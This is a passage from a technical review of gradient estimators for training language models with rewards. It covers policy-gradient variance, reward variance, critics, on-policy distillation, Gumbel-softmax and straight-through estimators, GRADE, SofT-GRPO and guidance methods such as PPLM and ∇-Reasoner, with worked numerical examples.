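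*Back to Basics* (Ahmadian et al., 2024) argues that variance is mild because reinforcement learning starts from a pretrained model. For example, a 1,000-token response might contain 950 near-certain choices (0.99 against 0.01) and 50 even choices between two tokens. The energy formula gives this response an average energy of about 44, compared with nearly 1,000 for a response of the same length from an untrained model with a flat distribution. A long response from a pretrained model can therefore be only as noisy as a far shorter one from an untrained model.

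The Tencent measurements limit this argument. The model had already been pretrained and instruction-tuned, yet noise still exceeded the gradient at every batch size up to 16,384 responses. But the same runs show that training works despite this noise when the steps are small. Ahmadian and colleagues also studied learning from human feedback rather than long reasoning, so a method that is stable in their setting could fail on responses of 8,192 tokens.

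The evidence that variance causes the collapses is mixed. Li and colleagues compared their baseline with two corrections for the mismatch between the software that generates text and the software that trains on it. The corrections helped when the model answered in one turn but not when it ran code over several turns. Their baseline kept training stable in both settings, which points to a cause other than the mismatch. However, *Two Clocks* reports runs in which accuracy collapsed while the gradient's length stayed normal, so a surge in its length can't explain every failure.

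### Rewards that barely distinguish the responses

A pass-or-fail reward carries at most one bit of information per rollout, whether the response has 50 tokens or 50,000. The amount is the entropy −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), where p is the success rate. It is one bit when the model succeeds half the time, but only 0.29 bits when it succeeds 5 percent of the time, because failure is then almost certain.

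Hard and easy prompts are also a problem for methods that compare responses in a group, because the responses are more likely to all earn the same reward. When they do, every advantage is zero and the group contributes no gradient. With binary rewards and independent rollouts that each succeed with probability p, this happens in a fraction pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ of groups of size G.

| Success rate | Groups of 8 without a gradient | Groups of 16 | Groups of 32 |
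|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 92% | 85% | 72% |
| 5% | 66% | 44% | 19% |
| 20% | 17% | 3% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 0.8% | below 0.01% | below 0.01% |

A success rate of 95 percent gives the same shares of uniform groups as 5 percent, except that the rollouts in these groups all succeed instead of all failing. Uniform groups contribute no gradient, but they don't bias a leave-one-out estimate, because its average over all groups is still correct. They do waste the computation spent on their rollouts, and the whole gradient comes from the few remaining groups.

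DAPO discards uniform groups and keeps sampling until it has enough mixed ones. At a 5 percent success rate and eight responses per group, that takes about three groups, or 24 rollouts, for every group it can use. The Tencent team also filtered out uniform groups, but favoured prompts with an estimated pass rate near 50 percent so that it discarded fewer groups. Xu and Ding don't use groups. Their method compares each response with a running success rate for its prompt, so at 5 percent a failure has an advantage of −0.05 and a success has 0.95, before normalisation over the batch. Qwen3-8B scored on average 3.4 percentage points higher on five difficult maths benchmarks with this method than with GRPO. But each failure still only makes one wrong answer slightly less likely, and training can't reinforce a right answer until the model samples one.

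When all the responses are correct, a finer reward can still differ between them. *Gradients Know What Outcomes Don't* adds a bonus that depends on a response's similarity to an expert's solution. On six training problems, correct responses that used the expert's method had an average similarity of 0.45, compared with 0.13 for those that used another method. The bonus therefore also favours the expert's method over other valid methods.

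Reward models can suffer from a milder form of the same problem. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies reward variance, which measures how much the reward differs between responses that the model is likely to give. For a pass-or-fail reward it is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of passing. Reward variance is a property of the reward and the model, so generating more rollouts doesn't change it, whereas the variance of the gradient estimate measures sampling error and shrinks toward zero as the number of rollouts grows.

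Low reward variance makes the true gradient small. Suppose a model gives two responses with almost equal probability, and almost never gives a third, which is gibberish. One reward model scores them 0.51, 0.50 and 0, and a second scores them 1, 0.5 and 0. Both have perfect accuracy because they rank all three correctly. But since the gibberish is so rare, the gradient depends on the gap between the two likely responses, which is 0.01 under the first reward model and 0.5 under the second. Training therefore starts out 50 times slower with the first, even if the trainer computes every gradient exactly.

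Razin and colleagues prove a version of this for any language model that generates token by token. The training time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as the reward variance to the power −1/3. If the reward variance is a thousand times smaller, this lower bound is ten times higher. For a simplified model with a separate logit for every response, they also prove that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with a very inaccurate one. The proofs assume exact gradients and very small steps, but they report the same pattern in experiments with sampled gradients and models of up to 8 billion parameters. In some of these experiments, a learned reward model led to better results than the true reward because it separated the likely responses more clearly.

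### Learned values and token-level credit

Several methods reduce the noise without differentiating the reward. In the example with A and B tokens, a perfect critic would remove all the noise. Before each choice, the critic would predict the sum of the contributions so far, because the remaining contributions average to zero. After the choice, its prediction would change by rₜ. Using this change as the token's advantage leaves only sₜrₜ, which is always 0.5.

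Real critics make errors, and those errors bias the gradient. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026) measures this bias and the noise in simulated control tasks, where about two million rollouts can approximate the true gradient. In a simulated running task, PPO's critic reduced the noise but also made the average update less aligned with the true gradient. GRPO had more noise, which grew with the length of the task. Larger batches average out noise but don't correct bias, so GRPO catches up with PPO as the batch grows, though it needs a larger batch to do so on longer tasks. It is less certain whether the same trade-off holds for large language models, where running two million rollouts per measurement is impractical.

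A critic is not needed to give each token the right credit on average. *Response-Level Rewards Are All You Need for Online Reinforcement Learning in LLMs* (He, Xia and colleagues, 2025) proves that if a response's score is the sum of unobserved per-token rewards, training on the score alone still gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient. Token-level credit can therefore reduce the noise in the estimate, but there is no bias for it to correct. The paper's own method, TRePO, generates extra completions from intermediate points in a response and uses their average score to judge each token. This needs no critic, but it takes many more rollouts.

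Methods that use less compute redistribute the response's single advantage across its tokens, giving more weight to those that seem important. *ARCA* (Lafuente-Mercado, 2026) describes several rules for choosing the weights, such as favouring tokens that the model considered improbable. These rules add no information about which tokens caused the outcome. They can also bias the gradient, because a token's weight depends on which token the model sampled.

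Lafuente-Mercado also argues that such rules can fail under LoRA, a common method that saves memory by training small added matrices and leaving the original weights fixed. The trained model then stays close to the original, so measures of uncertainty mostly reflect the original model, and differences between the two models can be too small to be useful. ARCA instead weights each token by how much the added matrices change its hidden state. In a small test with Qwen3-1.7B, the token weights were neither spread evenly nor concentrated on a few tokens. Accuracy was competitive with that of the other rules, which is weak evidence that better-placed credit improves the model.

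### On-policy distillation

A second language model can score every token. In on-policy distillation, the model being trained (the student) writes a response, and a stronger model (the teacher) computes how probable each token of that response would have been under its own distribution. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* (2025), from an AI company, sets the advantage of each token to

Aₜ = log π_teacher(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) − log π_student(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

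If the student gave a token a probability of 0.4 and the teacher gives it 0.1, the advantage is −1.39. If the student gave it 0.2 and the teacher gives it 0.6, the advantage is 1.10. The trainer uses these advantages in the ordinary policy gradient, so the method needs the teacher's probabilities but not its gradient. On average, the update reduces the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence at each position of the student's own text. This divergence measures how far the student's distribution is from the teacher's.

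A token's advantage no longer includes the variation of the other T − 1 tokens, but the update ignores how the token affects the text after it. Thinking Machines found no practical benefit from including those later effects. The method also works on unfinished responses, and the teacher can score a whole response in one pass, which takes much less compute than generating it.

In one of the company's examples, a student model treated a question about ice cubes in a frying pan as pure arithmetic and overlooked that the ice would melt. A verifier would have given the whole response a zero. The teacher instead gave low probabilities to the tokens that began the mistaken lines of reasoning, and it did not penalise the wrong final answer, which followed predictably from the text before it.

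For the most direct comparison with reinforcement learning, Thinking Machines trained Qwen3-8B-Base on maths problems with a policy gradient, then used the result as the teacher for a fresh copy of the same base model. The student matched the teacher in fewer than 10 gradient steps, whereas the policy gradient had taken 70. Because the student also used shorter responses and smaller batches, it needed an estimated 50 to 100 times less computation. This estimate leaves out the computation that reinforcement learning used to find the skill in the first place, and Thinking Machines says that reinforcement learning spends most of its computation on search.

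A second experiment started from Qwen3-8B-Base trained on 400,000 worked solutions, which solved 60 percent of the AIME 2024 problems. On-policy distillation raised this to 70 percent in about 150 steps. The company also cites figures from Qwen's developers, who started with a model that scored 55 percent. Reinforcement learning raised its score to 67.6 percent in 17,920 GPU hours, while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4 percent in 1,800. The GPU hours don't include training the teacher, so distillation saves the most compute for a developer who already has one.

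The teacher can also be an earlier version of the student. Thinking Machines trained Qwen3-8B on internal company documents, which lowered its score on an instruction-following test from 85 to 79 percent. Distillation from the original model brought the score back to 83 percent, and the model kept its new knowledge. LMSYS's *OPD Support in Miles* (2026) later applied self-distillation to Qwen3.5-35B-A3B without a reward for correct answers. The student learned the teacher's shorter reasoning and performed as well as before. Developers have since extended the method to several teachers. According to Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026), NVIDIA trained Nemotron 3 Ultra with more than ten teachers, each specialised in its own domain.

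More feedback per token is not always better. A large gap between the teacher's and student's probabilities may reflect only a difference in style. *SFT, RL, and On-Policy Distillation Through a Distributional Lens* makes this point about self-distillation and argues that self-distillation updates contain more noise and bias than updates based on a verifiable reward. The blog post *On Policy Distillation* (2026) also discusses research that found the token-level estimate to be brittle when the student has to write long sequences.

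### Splitting the gradient between reasoning and answer

When the correct answer is known, part of the gradient needs no score-function estimate at all. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, divide a response into a chain of reasoning c and a final answer. Their method, JEPO, samples only the reasoning. It then computes the probability that the model would give the reference answer a* after that reasoning, and maximises the average logarithm of this probability:

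L(θ) = E[log π(a* | x, c)]

The weights affect L in two ways, because they determine both which reasoning the model samples and how probable the reference answer is afterwards. Applying the product rule to the expectation gives one term for each:

∇L = E[log π(a* | x, c) ∇log π(c | x) + ∇log π(a* | x, c)]

The term with ∇log π(c | x) is a score-function estimate whose reward is the log-probability of the reference answer. The other term is the gradient of ordinary supervised training on the reference answer, and backpropagation computes it exactly for each sampled chain of reasoning. JEPO can subtract a leave-one-out baseline from the reward without adding bias.

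Suppose one chain of reasoning leads to the right answer with probability 0.8 and another with probability 0.2. A verifier scores a sampled answer, so on average it gives the better chain a 0 in one rollout out of five and the worse chain a 1 equally often. JEPO scores each chain by the log-probability of the right answer, which is always −0.22 for the better chain and −1.61 for the worse one. This removes the noise from sampling the answer. JEPO's exact gradient term also makes the right answer more probable after both chains.

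The objective L is a lower bound on the logarithm of the probability of answering correctly. If the two chains are equally likely, the model gives the right answer half the time, and the logarithm of 0.5 is −0.69, while L, the average of the two logarithms, is −0.92. Tang and colleagues tighten the bound by sampling several chains and averaging their probabilities before taking the logarithm, but this tends to make the score-function term noisier.

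In experiments on maths problems with checkable answers, JEPO was as effective as reinforcement learning with a verifier. It can also learn from data that no simple program can check, such as written proofs. There it gave the reference proofs a higher probability than supervised training did, but a high probability for one reference proof doesn't show that the model's own proofs are valid. When the answer is only a few tokens long, nearly all of the response is reasoning. The score-function term still provides the gradient for that reasoning, and longer chains still add noise.

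## Can a reward be differentiated through discrete tokens?

A derivative of the reward with respect to one token would leave out the noise that the rest of the response adds to a policy gradient. In the earlier example of 101 tokens, each worth 1 or −1, that noise was ten times as large as the true derivative. Suppose the trainer replaces each token with its average contribution, 2p − 1, where p is the probability of the token worth 1, and differentiates the total. The derivative for one logit is exactly 0.5 every time, because the other 100 terms don't depend on that logit.

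This shortcut is exact only because the reward is a sum of the tokens' contributions. For most rewards, scoring an average of the tokens gives a different result from averaging their scores, so the gradient is wrong on average.

### The pathwise gradient of a continuous variable

A pathwise gradient needs a random variable that moves smoothly when the parameters of its distribution move. A Gaussian variable x with mean μ and standard deviation σ has this property, because it can be written as x = μ + σε, where the noise ε doesn't depend on μ or σ. With ε held fixed, a small increase in μ increases x by the same amount, so

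∂E[f(x)]/∂μ = E[f′(μ + σε)]

Mohamed and colleagues describe this step as pushing the parameters into the function. The expectation is then over ε alone, so ordinary differentiation applies to each sample.

If f(x) = x² and x is normally distributed with μ = σ = 1, the true derivative of the expected value of f with respect to μ is 2μ = 2. The pathwise estimate from one sample is 2x, which has a variance of 4. The score-function estimate is x²(x − 1), which has a variance of 30, or 18 with the expected value of f as a baseline.

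The order reverses for other functions. The table compares the two estimators for f(x) = sin(kx), which oscillates faster as k increases, with μ = 0 and σ = 1.

| k | True derivative | Pathwise variance | Score-function variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.0000005 | 0.020 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.20 | 0.34 |
| 10 | almost 0 | 50 | 0.50 |

The pathwise estimate is k cos(kx), so its variance grows in proportion to k² when k is large. The score-function estimate multiplies the noise ε by a number between −1 and 1, so its variance never exceeds 1. Mohamed and colleagues plot the same pattern for cos(kx) and conclude that no estimator has the lowest variance for every function. Differentiating through a reward model could therefore give noisier gradients than using only its scores, if those scores stay in a narrow range but change sharply between nearby inputs.

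### Why sampling a token blocks the gradient

A token can also be written as a function of parameters and noise. In the earlier example, three answers have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and only the second earns a reward. If each answer is a single token, the sampler draws a number u between 0 and 1 and outputs the first token when u is below 0.5, the second when u is between 0.5 and 0.8, and the third otherwise.

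If the second token gains 0.01 of probability from the third, the upper threshold moves from 0.80 to 0.81. The outcome changes only for draws between those two values, where the reward jumps from 0 to 1. The expected reward therefore rises by 0.01, a slope of 1. But for any particular draw u, a small enough movement of the threshold changes nothing, so the pathwise derivative is zero. Its average is also zero, because the slope comes entirely from the jumps, which the derivative doesn't capture.

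Models with continuous outputs, such as many image generators, avoid this problem. For text, the trainer has to replace the discrete choice of each token with a smooth substitute.

### Soft tokens

The simplest smooth replacement for a discrete token is a soft token, but training then maximises the score of a blended input instead of the average score of real tokens.

Suppose the three tokens have the one-dimensional embeddings −1, 0 and 1, and the reward model scores an embedding e as 1 − e². The token rewards are still 0, 1 and 0, with an expected reward of 0.3. The soft token is 0.5 × −1 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 = −0.3, which scores 1 − 0.09 = 0.91. The two zero-reward tokens lie on opposite sides of the good one, so the average embedding falls near it and scores almost as high.

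The gradient is misleading too. At −0.3 the slope of the reward is 0.6. The soft token's derivative with respect to each logit is the token's probability times the distance of its embedding from −0.3, which gives (−0.35, 0.09, 0.26). Multiplying by 0.6 gives the soft gradient, shown here above the true one calculated earlier:

soft gradient: (−0.21, 0.054, 0.156)

true gradient: (−0.15, 0.21, −0.06)

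The soft gradient raises the third token's logit almost three times as fast as the second's, even though the third token's reward is zero and the true gradient lowers its logit.

A small step along the soft gradient still raises the expected reward, mainly because it lowers the first token's probability. But the soft score reaches its maximum of 1 as soon as the first and third tokens are equally probable. If the trainer adjusts the three logits directly in small steps, this happens at probabilities of about 0.327, 0.346 and 0.327. The gradient is then zero, so training stops with an expected reward of only 0.35.

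The error also depends on the reward function's values between the tokens, which real text never uses. The function 1 − e − e² + e³ gives the three tokens the same rewards as before, so the true gradient is the same. But its slope at −0.3 is −0.13, so the soft gradient becomes (0.046, −0.012, −0.034), which lowers the probability of the only good token. Two reward models can therefore give the same reward to every real response and still produce soft gradients that point in opposite directions.

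### Gumbel-softmax

A soft token built from the probabilities alone is the same on every pass, so training doesn't cover the variety of responses the model would sample. Gumbel-softmax restores the randomness by building on the Gumbel-max trick, an exact method of sampling a token. For each vocabulary entry, the sampler draws a number uᵢ uniformly between 0 and 1, computes the noise gᵢ = −log(−log uᵢ), and adds it to the logit zᵢ. The entry with the largest sum becomes the token, and each entry is chosen with exactly its softmax probability.

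Choosing the largest sum is still a jump, so Gumbel-softmax replaces the choice with a softmax:

ỹᵢ = exp((zᵢ + gᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp((zⱼ + gⱼ)/τ)

The temperature τ > 0 controls how closely the result resembles a single token. The noise doesn't depend on the logits, so it plays the same role as ε in the Gaussian case.

Suppose the noise for the three tokens is 0.2, 1.1 and −0.3, and the logits are the logarithms of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The sums are −0.49, −0.10 and −1.91, so exact sampling would pick the second token. The relaxed version gives these weights:

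| Temperature | First token | Second token | Third token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.09 |
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.00 |

Lowering the temperature brings the weights closer to a real token, which reduces the bias but increases the variance. The derivative of a weight with respect to its own logit is ỹᵢ(1 − ỹᵢ)/τ. At a temperature of 2, the derivative never exceeds 0.125. At 0.1, it is close to zero whenever one token clearly wins, but reaches 2.5 when two tokens tie. At low temperatures, the size of these large derivatives is proportional to 1/τ and their frequency is proportional to τ, so halving the temperature roughly doubles the variance. At a temperature of zero, the bias would be gone, but the function would have no usable derivative.

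### The straight-through estimator

The straight-through estimator avoids scoring blended inputs. Software implements it with the expression

y = y_hard − stop(ỹ) + ỹ

where y_hard is the sampled token, written as a vector with a single 1, and stop(·) marks a value that backpropagation treats as a constant. The two soft terms cancel, so the reward model receives a real token, but only the last term contributes a gradient.

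*Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation* (2013) credits the straight-through estimator to Geoffrey Hinton's 2012 lecture on units that output 0 or 1. According to the paper, the estimator is clearly biased, and its estimate is guaranteed to have the right sign only for a single layer of such units.

In the three-token example, the estimated gradient can have the wrong sign even when the model makes only one choice. The plain version of the estimator multiplies the slope of the reward at the sampled token by the soft token's derivative, (−0.35, 0.09, 0.26). The slope of 1 − e² is 2 at the first token, 0 at the second and −2 at the third. Its average is 0.5 × 2 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.6, the same as the slope at the soft token, so the average gradient is again (−0.21, 0.054, 0.156). The two methods agree here because the slope is a linear function of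 e. When the model samples the good token, the slope is zero, so the estimated gradient is zero too.

Liu, Dong and colleagues explain the source of the bias in *Bridging Discrete and Backpropagation* (2023) by writing the true gradient as a weighted sum of the reward differences between pairs of tokens. The straight-through estimator replaces each difference with a straight-line prediction, the slope at one token times the distance to the other. (*Categorical Reparameterization with Denoising Diffusion models* (2026) gives the same derivation.) The slope at the first token is 2, so the predicted gain is 2 from moving to the second token and 2 × 2 = 4 from moving to the third. The real gains are 1 and 0, so the estimator pushes harder toward the third token even though moving there gains nothing.

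Liu and colleagues' method, ReinMax, averages the reward's slopes at both ends of each move between tokens. Between the first and third tokens, the slopes of 2 and −2 average to 0, which correctly predicts no gain. The prediction is exact for any quadratic reward and needs no second derivatives.

The next table compares the estimators on the three-token example. Variance is measured around each estimator's own average, and squared bias is the squared distance from that average to the true gradient.

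| Estimator | Average gradient | Squared bias | Variance of one sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score function, baseline 0.3 | (−0.15, 0.21, −0.06) | 0 | 0.079 |
| Soft token | (−0.21, 0.054, 0.156) | 0.075 | 0 |
| Straight-through | (−0.21, 0.054, 0.156) | 0.075 | 0.48 |
| ReinMax | (−0.15, 0.21, −0.06) | 0 | 0.86 |

The soft token's bias is about as large as the noise in a single rollout. Averaging 16 rollouts reduces the score-function error to 0.005, but averaging does not reduce the soft token's bias. The straight-through estimator does worst here because it has the same bias and six times the variance of the score-function estimate. However, the example contains only one token, so it doesn't show the main advantage of a pathwise gradient, which is that it is unaffected by noise from the rest of a long response.

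ReinMax is exact for only some rewards. It multiplies the reward's derivative at the sampled value by a weight, and He and Wu (2026), in *Extending Pathwise Gradients to Discrete Random Variables via Finite-Order Relaxation*, prove that no estimator of this form can be unbiased for every smooth function of a discrete variable. Their proof uses a smooth bump that equals 1 at one possible value, is flat there, and is zero around all the others. Its derivative is zero at every value the variable can take, so any such estimator returns zero. But the function's average equals the probability of the chosen value, which changes with the parameters. A reward model could in principle behave like this bump, with different scores for different tokens but zero slope at each of them.

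He and Wu therefore aim for exactness only on polynomials up to a chosen degree. The straight-through estimator is exact for degree 1 and ReinMax for degree 2. Raising the degree further can increase the variance. In their experiments with models of counts, the higher-degree estimator did not always train the better model.

Experiments on small generative models also don't settle whether bias or noise matters more. Liu and colleagues report that ReinMax handles difficult problems better than REINFORCE-style methods because a derivative contains more information than a single score. They also report that it converges more slowly on some simple problems because of its bias. *MuProp* (2015) found that the straight-through estimator works well in practice, but that an unbiased alternative clearly beat it on certain tasks. EntRGi, a guidance method for text by Tejaswi and colleagues, mixes soft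 and real tokens.

### GRADE: training a language model by backpropagation

GRADE, Nel's method for backpropagating from a reward model into the language model's weights, applies these relaxations to every token of a response. At each position it keeps the 256 most probable tokens, applies Gumbel-softmax to them, and feeds the weighted embedding back into the language model as the next input. The reward model receives the same soft sequence. A second version, GRADE-STE, uses straight-through tokens, so both networks receive discrete tokens in the forward pass.

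Nel tested both versions on IMDB film reviews. The model, Qwen3-4B with LoRA, had to continue the opening of a review in a positive tone, using at most 64 tokens. The reward model was a sentiment classifier with the same architecture, trained on 5,000 separate reviews, and was more than 90 percent accurate. Nel trained a model with each method for 250 updates of 16 responses, then tested each model once on 25,000 held-out reviews.

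| Method | Test reward | Reported gradient variability | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRADE-STE | 0.763 | 0.003 | 2 hours |
| REINFORCE | 0.617 | 0.050 | 1 hour |
| GRADE | 0.590 | 68.44 | 2 hours |
| PPO | 0.510 | not reported | 1.5 hours |

Nel attributes the success of GRADE-STE to low-variance gradients, and offers in support a proposition that the Gumbel-softmax gradient never has higher variance than the policy gradient under mild conditions on the reward. The argument is a sketch that relies on pathwise gradients usually having lower variance for smooth functions. But sin(10x) is smooth, and its pathwise gradient has 100 times the variance of its policy gradient. The proposition also can't hold at every temperature, because the Gumbel-softmax gradient's variance grows without limit as the temperature approaches zero, while the policy gradient's variance doesn't depend on the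 temperature.

The measurements contradict the proposition as well. Plain GRADE is the estimator the proposition describes, and its reported variability is more than 1,000 times that of REINFORCE. (The paper labels these figures variances in its table and standard deviations in its text, but the ranking is the same either way.) Nel also reports exploding gradients, with norms sometimes above 200, and attributes them to the mismatch between soft and real tokens.

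The temperature probably contributed to that mismatch. It was meant to fall from 2.0 to 0.5 over 2,000 updates, but the runs stopped after 250, at about 1.82. If one token has a probability of 0.9 and the other 255 share the rest equally, a temperature of 2 lowers the likely token's weight to 0.16, ignoring the noise. Most of the soft token then comes from tokens the model would almost never write. During training, plain GRADE's reward stayed near 0.35, while its ordinary text scored 0.590 in the test.

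The length of the backward path is another possible cause. Each soft token affects all later ones, so part of the gradient passes through up to 64 generation steps in sequence. A factor of 1.1 at each step would multiply it by about 450 in total, and a factor of 0.9 would multiply it by about 0.001. A score-function estimate avoids this chain because it treats the sampled tokens as fixed inputs.

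GRADE-STE's figure of 0.003 is lower than REINFORCE's, but this does not show that its gradients are more accurate. Noise matters relative to the size of the average gradient, which Nel does not report. All the runs used the AdamW optimiser, which rescales each weight's gradient by its recent size, so making all the gradients ten times smaller would barely change the updates. Gradients can also have low variance and still be biased.

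The comparison of rewards also has problems. GRADE-STE moved much further from the starting model, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence of about 10 to 12, while REINFORCE's divergence stayed near zero. Nel takes this as a sign that stable gradients allow larger updates. But the training objective subtracts 0.1 times the divergence from the reward. If the plotted divergence is the one in the objective, the penalty for GRADE-STE is 1.0 to 1.2, which is larger than its reward. REINFORCE, with a reward of 0.617 and almost no penalty, would then do better on the objective that both methods were trained to maximise. The results include no measure of fluency that could show how the extra drift affected the text.

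REINFORCE's small divergence also suggests that it had barely begun to learn. All methods used the same learning rate, and Nel doesn't describe tuning any of the baseline methods individually. REINFORCE took half as long per update, so it could have made twice as many updates in the same time. Its reward baseline was a running average over all prompts, and the experiment didn't include GRPO or leave-one-out. Each update used only 16 responses, compared with 512 or more in the Tencent measurements. Nel's significance tests compare rewards from the last 50 updates of training, so they don't measure how much the results would vary between runs.

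The experiment shows that a straight-through gradient can train a 4-billion-parameter model through 64 generated tokens without becoming unstable. Positive sentiment is an easy target for this gradient because individual words carry much of it, and a classifier can reward each of them. A mathematical answer depends on many tokens in combination, so the effect of replacing one of them is harder to predict from a local slope.

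GRADE requires a reward model that shares the language model's vocabulary, because a mixture of one model's tokens has no direct equivalent in another's. This excludes many existing reward models. GRADE is also limited by memory. Storing a weight for each of 32,000 vocabulary entries at 64 positions takes about 2 million numbers per response, though restricting each position to 256 tokens reduces this to about 16,000. The software must also keep or recompute the network's intermediate values for every generation step. Nel recomputes them, which saves memory but takes time. The reasoning runs described earlier allowed 8,192 tokens, 128 times as many as this experiment.

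### SofT-GRPO: soft tokens with a scalar reward

Soft tokens can also be used for reasoning, without differentiating the reward. In soft thinking, a model writes its reasoning as soft tokens and only its final answer as ordinary text. The hope is that a mixture of embeddings can express an idea that no single word captures, or keep several lines of reasoning open at once.

Policy gradients don't apply directly to reasoning with soft tokens. The mixture at each step follows from the token probabilities without sampling, so repeated attempts would produce the same reasoning, leaving no alternatives to compare. *Soft Tokens, Hard Truths* (2025) adds Gaussian noise to each soft token. The noisy token's probability density then has a simple formula, and its logarithm can replace the token's log-probability in REINFORCE.

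Zheng and Lee (2025), in *SofT-GRPO*, argue that noise on the embeddings can produce vectors that no mixture of tokens could match. They add Gumbel noise to the log-probabilities instead and pass the result through Gumbel-softmax at a temperature of 0.1, which keeps each input close to a real token. The trainer stores the noisy values g′ᵢ = log pᵢ + gᵢ from the rollout. Under the current weights, the log-density of those stored values is

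Σ [−(g′ᵢ − log pᵢ) − exp(−(g′ᵢ − log pᵢ))]

GRPO uses this sum in place of the log-probability of a sampled token, with the usual pass-or-fail reward for the final answer.

The derivative of the log-density with respect to log pᵢ is 1 − exp(−gᵢ). For the noise values used earlier, 0.2, 1.1 and −0.3, the derivatives are 0.18, 0.67 and −0.35. If the answer is correct, the update raises the second token, which the noise had boosted most, and lowers the third. The derivatives average to zero over the noise, as with any score function. Zheng and Lee call the technique a reparameterisation, but the gradient is still a score-function estimate. The estimate works with any verifier, and it still has the usual variance that comes from multiplying every step by one reward.

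Zheng and Lee trained three models with between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters on about 40,000 maths problems and tested them on five benchmarks. SofT-GRPO raised average single-attempt accuracy by only 0.13 percentage points over ordinary GRPO, but it raised the share of problems solved at least once in 32 attempts by 2.19 points. For the smallest model, ordinary GRPO reduced this share from 83.2 to 82.4 percent, whereas SofT-GRPO raised it to 85.2 percent. The method therefore seems to help more by preserving variety between attempts than by improving a typical attempt.

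Part of this gain may come from how the models generate text rather than how they were trained. Zheng and Lee also had the models trained with ordinary GRPO reason in soft tokens at test time. The 3-billion-parameter version then solved 57.3 percent of problems within 32 attempts, compared with 57.1 percent for SofT-GRPO. For the other two sizes, SofT-GRPO was still about 2 points ahead.

Replacing Gumbel noise with Gaussian noise lowered the smallest model's single-attempt accuracy from 61.4 to 53.8 percent, below the 56.3 percent it had before training. Training also collapsed when Zheng and Lee raised the Gumbel-softmax temperature from 0.1 to 0.25, or when they stopped excluding the least probable tokens. They suspect that the soft inputs had moved too far from the embeddings the model was trained on. In GRADE, blended inputs can distort the reward model's scores, whereas here they disrupt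 the language model's own reasoning.

*The Weight of Silence* (2026) adapts the recipe to a chess model that has four silent "thought" positions before it names a move. It adds straight-through gradients so the update can pass back from the words the model writes to the thought positions, while the reward remains a scalar. At first the noise had almost no effect, because the highest-scoring token still won nearly every time. Dividing the logits by 4 before adding the noise, and keeping only the top 20 candidates, made the choice of token vary. However, the model had learned to use its own hidden states at the thought positions, and switching to token embeddings reduced its share of legal moves from 48 to 44 percent before the new training began.

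## How do guidance methods use the reward gradient of a single response?

Guidance methods apply soft tokens and straight-through gradients to one response without changing the language model's weights. They need no training run, so a developer can immediately pair an existing language model with a new reward model. But they have to repeat the gradient computation for every response.

### Earlier guidance methods

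Guidance was common in image generation before researchers applied it to large language models. An image diffusion model starts from random noise and removes some of it at each step. In classifier guidance, which Dhariwal and Nichol used in 2021, a separate classifier scores how well the unfinished image fits a chosen class, such as "dog". The sampler computes the gradient of this score with respect to the pixels and shifts the next denoising step along it. Pixel values are continuous, so the shifted image is still a valid input for both the diffusion model and the classifier. Tejaswi and colleagues cite image guidance as the motivation for their work on text. Text is harder to guide this way because shifting a token's embedding usually produces a vector that doesn't match any token.

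Dathathri and colleagues' *Plug and Play Language Models* (2019) avoids this problem by changing the language model's hidden activations, which are continuous. Their method, PPLM, takes its gradient from a small classifier for an attribute such as a topic or a positive tone. The classifier can be a list of words the user chooses, or a single trained layer with 100,000 times fewer parameters than the language model.

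*Plug-and-Play Conversational Models* (2020) applies PPLM to dialogue and describes its update. Before each new token, PPLM adds a correction to the stored activations for the text so far. The correction starts at zero and moves along the sum of two gradients, one that raises the classifier's log-probability for the attribute and one that keeps the text likely under the unmodified language model. The model then predicts the next token from the corrected activations. The classifier scores only the text written so far, so PPLM doesn't account for whether a token will lead to a good ending.

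COLD, which Qin and colleagues introduced in 2022, optimises the whole response at once. It represents the response as a table of logits z, with one row per position, and gives the table a differentiable score s(z) that combines fluency with the user's constraints. It then repeats a Langevin step, which adds random noise ε to ordinary gradient ascent:

z ← z + η ∇s(z) + √(2η) ε

Gradient ascent alone would climb to the nearest peak of the score. With the noise and small enough steps, COLD samples tables of logits from a distribution in which higher-scoring tables are more probable. Finally, COLD converts the logits into ordinary tokens.

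Wang and colleagues say that optimising a whole sequence in this way is unsuitable for reasoning because it is unstable and often produces broken text or fails to converge. They add that earlier methods of this kind often ignored how changing one token affects the probability of the tokens after it.

### How ∇-Reasoner revises a draft

Wang and colleagues' own method, ∇-Reasoner, also optimises the logits of a whole response, but it uses the result to choose only one token. The language model writes everything else in the usual way, which keeps the text fluent. The basic algorithm has five steps:

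1. The language model writes a complete draft and records the logits at every position.
2. An inner loop adjusts all these logits for 20 gradient steps.
3. The sampler draws a new first token from the adjusted logits.
4. If this token differs from the draft's first token, the language model writes a new continuation after it. The reward model scores both complete responses, and the algorithm keeps the new token only if the new response scores higher.
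5. The chosen token joins the prompt, and the procedure starts again at the next position.

The inner loop minimises

L(y) = −λ r(x, y) − log π(y | x)

where λ sets the weight of the reward. The second term penalises text that the language model considers unlikely. Without it, the optimisation could drift towards text unlike anything the reward model can score reliably. At each position, both networks receive the token with the highest logit, and the gradient reaches the logits through the straight-through estimator, with the bias described in the previous section.

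The direction in which the loop pushes position i is the sum of three terms:

log π(· | x, y_<i) + Σ ∂log π(yⱼ | x, y_<j)/∂yᵢ + λ ∂r(x, y)/∂yᵢ

Here y_<i stands for the tokens before position i, and the sum runs over all later positions j. The first term favours tokens that fit the preceding text, the second favours tokens that make the rest of the draft more probable, and the third favours tokens that raise the reward of the complete response.

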